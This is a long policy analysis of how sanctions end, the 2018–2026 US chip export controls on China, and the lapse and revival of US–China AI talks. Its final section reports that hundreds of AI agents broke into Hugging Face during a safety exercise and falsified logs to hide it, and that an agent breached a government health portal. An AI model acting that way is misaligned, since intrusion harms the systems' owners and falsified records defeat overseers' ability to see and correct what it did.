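Fewer than half of the cases ended with the target making meaningful concessions, and fewer than a third with complete compliance. In another dataset, on threats and sanctions, about 30 per cent of cases were full or partial successes, according to Grauvogel and Attia. The figure depends on what counts as a concession, but senders often lift sanctions without getting what they wanted. In 2002, for example, the EU resumed the development aid to Sudan that it had suspended after the 1989 coup, although the government's human rights record was still notorious.

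A sanction can end because the target complies or because the sender gives up, and once one happens, the other can't. In *The termination of international sanctions*, Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020) analysed the two outcomes separately and found different causes. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to give up when they had a new leader or were politically aligned with the target.

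The leadership finding suggests that elections in the sender country offer a chance to end a restriction, but the effect may be weaker in democracies. Grauvogel and Attia cite earlier work by McGillivray and Stam, who found that a change of leader made sanctions much more likely to end when the sender was not a democracy. In a democracy, a new president may depend on the same voters and industries as the last one. Obama's decision on the 44 countries shows that a change of president can matter in the United States, though those sanctions fell partly on friendly democracies and had few defenders.

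Senders have reasons to keep a failed sanction. Ending it wastes the effort of setting it up, and leaders who promised voters they would be firm look weak if they stop without a concession. Grauvogel and Attia also describe a pressure to end sanctions, "sanctions fatigue", which grows as businesses at home focus more on lost sales. As with the American satellite controls, whether a sanction lasts largely depends on who bears the cost.

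How long a sanction lasts also depends on how the sender designs it. Attia and Grauvogel (2023) find that sanctions end sooner when the sender states clearly what would end them, and last significantly longer when the sender changes its goals or invests in monitoring. Clear conditions may shorten sanctions because the target knows what it would have to do and can decide to do it. Changing goals may prolong them because a target that expects new demands after each concession has little reason to make the first. A monitoring committee may prolong a sanction because it can keep the sanction effective, and because ending the sanction also means abandoning the investment in the committee.

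These results may overstate what better drafting could achieve. Senders can most easily write clear conditions when they want something specific, such as an election after a coup, and those disputes may be easier to settle anyway. Senders probably also invest in monitoring when they expect a long dispute. Long sanctions also give senders more time to change their goals, which could explain some of the association between changed goals and longer sanctions.

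American sanctions are the least likely to include provisions for ending them. GIGA found expiry dates in only 5 per cent of US decisions and review provisions in about 10 per cent, and more than a third of the documents stated no clear objective. US sanctions also last the longest on average, which is consistent with design affecting duration. But UN sanctions are the most carefully designed and last the second longest. Careful drafting can't guarantee that they end quickly, because most concern armed conflicts and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution to lift them.

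GIGA reports that senders removed their sanctions step by step in more than 43 per cent of cases. The EU, for example, gradually shortened its list of sanctioned Zimbabwean officials and companies from 2010 to 2014. Belgium wanted relief for diamond firms, the Netherlands wanted to reward modest reforms, and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure over human rights abuses. American sanctions continued, and people in Zimbabwe tended to confuse them with the EU's, which weakened the signal the EU was trying to send.

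### What returns after a sanction ends

Kwon and colleagues studied trade before, during and after sanctions between 1950 and 2019. They estimate that complete trade bans eliminated about 58 per cent of trade between sender and target. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 19 to 78 per cent. Trade in dual-use manufactured goods fell the most among the five sectors they examined.

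Trade rose above its earlier level after bans of six years or less, but stayed below it after bans of 7 to 14 years. The data for the longer bans are too noisy to rule out a full recovery. Adjusted for differences such as distance and the purpose of the sanctions, trade relative to its earlier level was less than half as high after the longer bans as after the shorter ones.

Firms probably find new suppliers during a long ban and have little reason to switch back. The longest bans may also be between the most hostile countries, which would have traded less anyway. Either way, the legal end of a technology restriction does not show that the old relationship has returned.

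### Five American breaks

*Divorce or temporary separation?* (Prud'homme, Han and colleagues, 2025) looks at whole relationships instead of individual sanctions. It compares American breaks with Britain, Germany, Japan, Russia and China, and explains the outcomes by complementarities, the political and economic gains that two countries get from their relationship. These gains can come from trade and investment, security partnerships or a shared ideology.

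Past gains matter as well as present ones. Countries that have worked together for a long time build up supply chains, common standards and personal contacts, which make it hard to leave completely and easier to return. *Is Decoupling the End?* (2025), a summary from Nanyang Technological University, where Han works, presents this argument as a grid of strong or weak gains in the past and present. Countries with strong gains in both periods should stay together. If the gains were once strong but have weakened, the countries may eventually reconnect. If the gains were always weak, a break will probably last.

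The five cases follow three paths. Britain, Germany and Japan had close ties with the United States, broke with it through revolution or war, and later became major allies. The Soviet Union had weak ties with the United States, and the estrangement has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. China is in between, because its economy became closely tied to the American one from the 1980s, but political rivalry is now weakening those ties.

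This is a reasonable account of why some breaks last, but five cases are far too few to test it. Two of them, Germany and Japan, also have an obvious alternative explanation. The United States defeated and occupied both countries, helped to rebuild their political systems, and then wanted them as allies against the Soviet Union, which could have produced close relations even if earlier trade had been small. Separating the two explanations would require a country that the United States also defeated and occupied but had weak earlier ties with, and none of the five fits.

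Excluding Germany and Japan leaves three relationships, of which one recovered, one did not and one is undecided. Britain is the strongest evidence for the theory because the United States never occupied it. But Britain and the Soviet Union differed in many ways besides how much they had gained from their relationships with the United States, and comparing two countries cannot show which difference mattered. NTU's description of US–Soviet relations as always distant also leaves out the Second World War, when the two were allies. Their shared gains were large while they had a common enemy and shrank quickly afterwards.

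Complementarities are also hard to measure without looking at the outcome. Once it is known whether two countries reconnected, it is easy to judge the gains strong or weak to match. A fair test would rate the gains at the time of the break and then wait. The US opening to China in 1971 shows how difficult this is. An observer in 1965 might have rated the gains as negligible, because the United States and China hardly traded, and overlooked their shared interest in opposing Moscow. That interest fits the theory, because political gains count, but it would have been hard to use the theory to predict the date of the opening.

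The theory is also about relationships as a whole, which can stay bad while particular kinds of cooperation recover, as the hotline and the space station showed. Even if the theory is right that estrangement between Washington and Moscow tends to last, we can infer little from it about how soon their engineers can work together. NTU's conclusion that decoupling is often temporary does not imply a quick recovery either, because a temporary break can last for decades.

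### From sanctions to export controls

Most sanctions are meant to change what a government does, but export controls on strategic technology are usually meant to keep a rival from becoming more capable. CoCom did not offer to end the embargo in return for a particular Soviet concession, because a concession would not have made a fast computer less useful to the Soviet military. Advice to state clear conditions for ending a sanction is therefore harder to follow with an export control. A government could still set technical conditions, for example by promising to remove a chip from the list once the rival makes an equivalent.

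Great powers also lack the weaknesses that make other targets comply. UN and EU sanctions mainly apply to countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, many of which are weaker than the states imposing them. A large state with its own industry and other trading partners can hold out longer. The end of CoCom is a partial exception, since it followed the collapse of the Soviet economy and state, but such a collapse can't be counted on to end other export controls.

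The Global Sanctions Data Base also has no separate category for technology controls. It sorts its cases into trade, financial, arms, military assistance, travel and other sanctions. Technology controls usually restrict only some goods, and Kwon and colleagues found no significant effect of partial trade sanctions on total trade. A control on advanced chips could greatly affect one industry but barely change a country's total trade.

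For these reasons, export controls between great powers probably last longer than the averages of 5 to 8 years. There have been too few such controls to calculate a reliable average for them, and several are still in force. Expiry dates may also do less to end restrictions than they appear to, since Congress has kept renewing the Wolf Amendment.

The findings about senders should carry over better, because the same governments impose both sanctions and export controls. Political alignment, new leaders and costs at home can all influence export controls. Disagreements among senders can too, as when Britain eased its controls on trade with China fourteen years before the United States ended its total embargo.

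## 2018–2026: US chip controls on China, tightened, eased and tightened again

On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and lifted the ban three months later. In May 2019 it restricted sales to ZTE's larger rival, Huawei, and those restrictions are now in their eighth year. The same president made both decisions and neither needed a vote in Congress, so a restriction that the executive can lift without Congress may still last for years.

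### The law and the lists

The department's power to control exports now comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence law. The act it replaced had an expiry date and lapsed in 2001. After that, presidents kept export controls in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. The 2018 act has no expiry date, so it stays in force unless Congress repeals it.

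The act lets the executive choose the goods, buyers and conditions. It also exempts the department from the usual duty to publish a proposal and collect comments before changing a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security used that exemption when it eased chip sales in January 2026. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen a control within days.

Some controls apply to particular buyers and others to particular products. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions, and anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules needs a licence. For product controls on AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lists its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so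 the chip's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the original threshold of 4,800.

Officials may review export licence applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means they almost always refuse. An administration can therefore open or close a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the licence requirement.

### ZTE and Huawei

The Commerce Department's 2018 ban on American sales to ZTE was supposed to last seven years. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American technology to Iran, and had then misled the department about punishing the staff responsible. The company depended so heavily on American chips that it stopped its main operations within a month of the ban. Trump then said he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept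 American compliance monitors. The department lifted the ban on 13 July.

The Senate voted to restore the ban in its version of the defence bill. Negotiators removed that provision, and the final law only stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE and Huawei. The same law contained the Export Control Reform Act.

Huawei also faced American charges over Iran, but Washington was more worried about its growing role in the world's telephone networks. In 2019 Trump told Xi that American firms could sell Huawei some goods, and officials granted some licences, but Huawei stayed on the list. In 2020 the department extended its restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

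ZTE could resolve its offence by paying a fine and meeting terms set out in a settlement. With Huawei, the concern was its strength as a Chinese technology company, which a fine could not resolve. The contrast fits Attia and Grauvogel's finding on clear conditions for ending sanctions, though ZTE's case was also easier to settle from the start.

### From one chip rule to the next

The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, it covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. A chip came under the rule only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data link on the A100 and sold the modified chip to China as the A800.

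In October 2023 the department dropped the data-link test and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the new thresholds. Although the H20 is much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training models, its fast memory makes it good at running them.

The United States also extended its controls over goods made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), released that December, covers some foreign products made with American technology, including chipmaking equipment. Unlike a CoCom decision, this kind of rule lets the United States restrict a foreign company's sales without the consent of that company's government, although it still needs that government's help with enforcement.

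Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, check more carefully whose chips they were making.
- The AI Diffusion Rule would have required permission to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. It gave better access to countries and buyers that accepted security conditions, as ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, and by then Trump's government had said it would not enforce it.

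### The quick reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. The ban lasted three months, until the government promised in July to grant licences. In August Trump announced that the United States would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Beijing then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

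In late May, the United States also restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction at the beginning of July.

These reversals came during a dispute over minerals. China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington announced its new rule on foreign products. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. American manufacturers soon ran short of them. By June the two governments were bargaining over mineral licences and American technology controls together.

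On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Previously, a listed company could get round the restrictions simply by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule counted holdings together, so it covered a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

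China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths, and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, both governments suspended their autumn measures for a year. They also suspended tariffs of 24 per cent on each other's goods but kept those of 10 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026).

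The department suspended the Affiliates Rule after it had been in force for about six weeks. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed the rule's provisions on 10 November 2025 and scheduled their return a year later. Officials must therefore act to keep the relief, whereas an expiry date usually means they must act to keep the restriction. The suspension preserves American bargaining power, but it also gives Chinese companies reason not to rely on the relief.

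### The opening for the H200

In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The rule that followed on 15 January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

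- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and few had by July. Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China, and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

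The conditions probably account for part of the delay. If all 880,000 approved chips had been one product, the seller would have needed to ship 1.76 million of them to American customers first. Chinese policy may also have contributed, since Beijing had already steered companies away from the H20. The H200 case shows that a licence from Washington does not restore trade if the other government does not want it.

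### Access to models and rented chips

In June 2026 a restriction briefly applied to AI models themselves, when foreigners lost access to the strongest models of the American company Anthropic. Because users reach these models over the internet and never hold a copy, a company can cut off or restore access almost immediately, whereas a seller no longer controls a chip once it has reached the customer.

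Chips in a third country are an intermediate case, because Chinese companies can rent them without importing them. The rule of 16 November 2026 targets these rentals. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule counts connected data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

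The rule also applies to chips already in place. An owner who starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit may need American permission, according to the National Law Review. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten adds that Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

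The department's decisions were by now hard to reconcile. It had approved almost 880,000 chips for delivery inside China, then required a licence before a foreign data centre could rent the equivalent of 760 to a Chinese company. A possible defence is that the January rule makes buyers identify themselves and limits sales, whereas Washington may have no record of who uses chips rented overseas. But a Chinese company may reasonably conclude that American permission depends on which officials have more influence at the time.

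The new rule removed one restriction, a control on exporting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Holland & Knight. That control was part of the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had never enforced.

### What has happened since November

China's Commerce Ministry said the data-centre rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry objected to American "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

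A week later China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which was due to expire on 27 November, to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users was never suspended. Ordinary buyers still need licences. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser therefore describes the step as an extension of relief from measures aimed at the United States, not the end of China's control system.

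Most of the truce expires earlier, on 10 January 2027. Bessent announced that date in September after talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, previously due to end on 9 November (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026), now ends on 10 January. So does the pause in China's October 2025 controls (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

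Neither side is satisfied. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, has asked for "concrete actions" on rare earths and farm purchases. On 25 November the US announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20 per cent on China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Short extensions keep both governments talking, but they are little use to a company deciding where to build a factory. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research showing that American firms affected by the 2018–19 tariff dispute took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. A firm that has paid for such a search won't go back to its old supplier because of a two-month extension.

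### What Congress has tried to fix in law

The executive branch imposed or relaxed every American chip control described so far. Congress granted it that power in 2018 but did not decide which chips could be exported to China. Congress came close to making that decision in 2025 with the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defence bill.

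Three bills had better prospects at the end of 2026. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to attach them to the defence bill. They are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to them |
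| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then impose American controls if talks fail |

The Overwatch Act has changed since January, when a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution. The current version would ban the sales outright. Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent, whereas Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. A later president could offer these chips in a negotiation if the ban had only an 18-month minimum, but would need Congress to lift a permanent one.

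Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would matter if he or a successor later wanted to allow the sales. The H200 falls below the proposed limit, so the executive branch would apparently still decide whether to allow its sale.

Support for the bills grew after a scandal over Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping China get restricted chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, and their House leader wants the controls in the final bill. The administration had helped draft parts of the bills but had not endorsed them by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

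Chipmakers succeeded this time mainly in softening details. An earlier version of the Match Act would have barred foreign companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but they would now need permission instead. Industry groups had also argued that tracking chips might be technically impossible. Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November, when it said it would require some overseas customers to run software that can locate their chips.

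### Did China's leverage shorten any restriction?

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case. The two governments suspended their autumn measures at the same time, for the same period, and have since extended both suspensions to the same day. It is hard to explain the matching dates as a coincidence or as the result of lobbying by American business.

The control on design software is almost as clear a case, because Washington lifted it while China was restoring supplies of rare earths. The case of the H20 chip is less clear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its return to the agreement on rare-earth magnets, but Nvidia had been lobbying hard, and some officials wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips. Minerals may explain the timing of the reversal better than the reason for it. There is even less reason to think they explain the H200 decision, since the Busan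 truce was already in place when Trump approved that chip's sale.

China has considerable power in these markets. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, though only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The article also concludes that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025.

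But that power has mostly affected new restrictions rather than existing ones. Huawei is still on the Entity List, and exporters still need a licence for advanced chips four years after the October 2022 rule. Threats of retaliation also did not prevent the data-centre rule. They may have led officials to drop other measures, but there is little public record of such decisions.

New measures are easier to trade away because companies have not yet reorganised around them and few officials have built careers on them, but age is probably only part of the reason. The Busan truce mostly returned both sides to their position of September 2025, relieving each of problems it had not faced two months earlier. The April controls on rare earths and the American chip rules remained in force. If restrictions made for bargaining are the easiest to bargain away, each government has a reason to create more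 of them.

### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced AI needs huge numbers of good chips, and that China cannot make enough of them without foreign chipmaking machines. Chinese companies' behaviour supports this, since they would have little reason to rent American chips in Malaysia, or pay smugglers for them, if they could buy equally good ones at home. By this argument, the controls on machines matter most, because they limit all of China's future chip production. Those controls are far from complete, as the Dutch equipment maker ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

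Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. A lead of that size could be valuable in a fast-moving field, for instance in finding and repairing software flaws before a rival can exploit them. But if the aim was to keep China out of advanced AI, it is a modest result for four years of controls.

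The estimate also cannot show how much of the lag the controls caused. It begins in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so there is no earlier period to compare. The United States has more capital and more established AI companies, which may explain part of the lag. Rented chips and published research may have kept the gap smaller than it would have been under a tighter embargo. The estimate covers only released models, not those either side keeps private.

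Opponents argue that the controls strengthen the competitors they are meant to hold back. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite law, warns that the proposed bills would encourage foreign competitors as that law did. The article reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Each sale gives Huawei money and experience for its next design, and customers who have written software for its chips will be harder for Nvidia to win back.

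The growth is impressive, but the count doesn't measure the chips' quality, and the controls are not the only cause. Beijing was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips before 2018, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them. Most of the 880,000 American chips approved by May, about one and a half times as many as Huawei shipped in six months, did not arrive. This suggests that self-reliance is now Chinese policy whatever Washington does. That weakens both the argument for selling chips to keep China dependent and the claim that relaxing controls would stop Huawei's rise.

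The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI overall by limiting the supply of computing power, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. The likely effect is delay, as CSET found for satellites, and the value of that delay depends on how the United States uses the extra months.

### Can the controls be traded away?

Some who favour the controls also think they can be traded for Chinese concessions. Their evidence is the Affiliates Rule, whose suspension helped to free supplies of rare earths. Washington also has fewer other things to bargain with now, because the Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026.

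The main chip controls are much harder to trade away in negotiations. If a chip would help a rival's military, as officials have said for four years, allowing its sale in return for concessions on soybeans or magnets makes little sense. If officials allow the sale anyway, other governments may doubt that the controls were ever about security and become less willing to restrict their own companies. Lawmakers may also take the decision away from the president, as the Overwatch Act would for Blackwell chips.

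China must also want what the United States is offering. An offer of Nvidia H200 chips loses value each year as Huawei's chips improve, and it is worth even less if Beijing expects Washington to withdraw permission to export them after the next scandal or election. China's leverage over minerals weakens too, because each threat to restrict supply gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries. Both sides may therefore do better to trade early, but that is also when each has the strongest reason to hold out for more.

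A narrow exchange is more plausible than a general one. Washington could promise to keep a particular measure suspended for several years. This would give up little of the American lead, and China could easily check that the promise was being kept. But the reward would be small and probably would not persuade Beijing to accept serious limits on its own AI development.

### The dates

The table shows how long each restriction lasted instead of a repair time, because these were not breaks in an official channel. It covers the period up to early December 2026, by which time only the ZTE ban had ended.

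| Restriction | Began | First eased or suspended | Length | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on supplying ZTE | 15 April 2018 | 13 July 2018 | 3 months | Ended |
| Huawei on the Entity List | May 2019 | Some licences from 2019 | 7½ years so far | In force |
| US controls on advanced chips for China | 7 October 2022 | 15 January 2026 | More than 4 years so far | In force; case-by-case review for some chips |
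| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | November 2025 | 2 years so far | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| US licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 20 months so far | Licence still needed |
| Chinese controls on seven rare earths | April 2025 | Supplies eased in mid-2025 | 20 months so far | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | 30 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 14 months so far | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
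| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | November 2025 | 14 months so far | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on data centres in third countries | 19 November 2026 | Not yet | Weeks so far | In force |

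## 2022–2026: how official US–China talks on AI began, lapsed and resumed

China cancelled three sets of regular talks with the American military on 5 August 2022, just after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The talks were for regional commanders, defence policy officials, and the officers who reviewed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. China also suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and drug trafficking. The first broad US rule on advanced chips followed two months later.

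The first official talks on AI came out of the effort to repair this break. They were held once, in 2024, and then lapsed. When AI talks resumed in 2026, different officials ran them.

### The military channels

Some contact continued, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia in November 2022. In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, the same day. In June China refused a meeting in Singapore between Austin and its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had been under American sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. China dismissed Li that October, which removed the obstacle without either side making a concession.

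On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to restart the military talks. The two countries' top officers spoke by video in December. Policy officials met in Washington in January 2024, and the officers who review encounters between the two militaries met in Hawaii in April. The regional commanders did not speak until September, ten months after the presidents' agreement.

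The Soviet Union and the United States kept their naval talks going through the worst tensions of the 1980s, when both needed them. China probably saw less need for talks with the United States. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol near America's, and some Chinese strategists argue that reliable crisis talks make Washington more willing to risk these patrols. A government that thinks its rival values a channel more than it does can close the channel to punish the rival.

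### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement.

The two delegations came for different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the meeting as specialised work on national security and AI risk. China's science ministry, internet regulator and other agencies supported its delegation, but Beijing seems to have wanted the talks mainly to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Washington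 was not willing to ease its chip controls in return for promises on safety.

This mismatch helps explain why neither government hurried to arrange a second round. Even so, each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI that year, and both still expected another meeting when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in late August. Biden left office in January 2025 before that meeting could happen.

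### Arms control stops, but Lima produces a nuclear statement

On 17 July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round of these talks the previous November, their first in almost five years. China linked arms control to the dispute over Taiwan but kept the newly restored military talks open, whereas two years earlier it had closed every channel.

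Four months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for care in developing military AI. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment in 2022, but China had not made it jointly with the United States before.

The statement covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. A state could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a leader with six minutes to decide might accept the recommendation. Neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report from May 2026, notes that little further cooperation had followed. The Lima statement is therefore a statement of shared intentions, not a working agreement. It is still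 useful evidence about linkage, because the presidents agreed on a nuclear question while the officials responsible for nuclear talks were not meeting.

### The science agreement returns without AI

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology on 31 January 1979, weeks after establishing diplomatic relations, and usually renewed it every five years. Joint research in those decades included a study of almost 250,000 Chinese women, which showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

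By 2023 many members of Congress thought the agreement helped China's military. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, while the two sides negotiated changes. It lapsed on 27 August 2024, and on 13 December the two sides signed a new version that runs for five years from the date of the lapse.

That gap of three and a half months is one of the shortest among these cases, largely because the negotiators never stopped talking. The new agreement is narrower than the old one. It covers only basic research between government agencies, adds rules on sharing data and protecting researchers, and excludes critical and emerging technologies. The US government puts AI in that category, so the agreement provides very little basis for joint work on AI safety.

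### January 2025 to May 2026

No official US–China talks on AI are known from the first sixteen months of Trump's second term. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters in July 2026, reported that talks planned for that September would be the first under Trump. Negotiators argued about AI chips during this period, but as trade goods. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI as one field in which the two countries might cooperate, but no talks followed for months.

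Private groups filled some of the gap. Delegations from the two countries met yearly to discuss the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that they discussed AI, semiconductors and ways for the two governments to communicate more. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such meetings at think tanks and universities by September 2026. Participants could keep ideas and contacts alive, but they had no authority to make commitments on anyone's behalf.

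The military talks continued. US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in the first days of April 2025 to review encounters at sea and in the air, the same week that Trump announced the tariffs that set off the trade war. Their talks had a standing agreement, a regular schedule and a dull, practical subject. The AI talks had none of these, and they lapsed without anyone cancelling them.

### The Beijing summit

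Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), it was the first visit by an American president in nine years. He and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May.

Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. The worry came from Anthropic's recent decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Criminal misuse is an easy subject for rivals to begin with, since neither government loses anything when criminals are kept from getting weapons.

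Relations over AI were otherwise poor. The White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and China had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent company with Chinese founders. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that it might help to discuss chips in separate meetings. His advice was sensible after Geneva, but the two governments did nearly the opposite and gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators.

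### The agents, and the September agreement

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

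No government ordered these break-ins, but they are dangerous between rivals because one state could mistake them for an attack by the other. If an American company's AI agent entered the control system of a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to guess whether the US government was behind it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An incident channel would give them a way to correct such a misreading.

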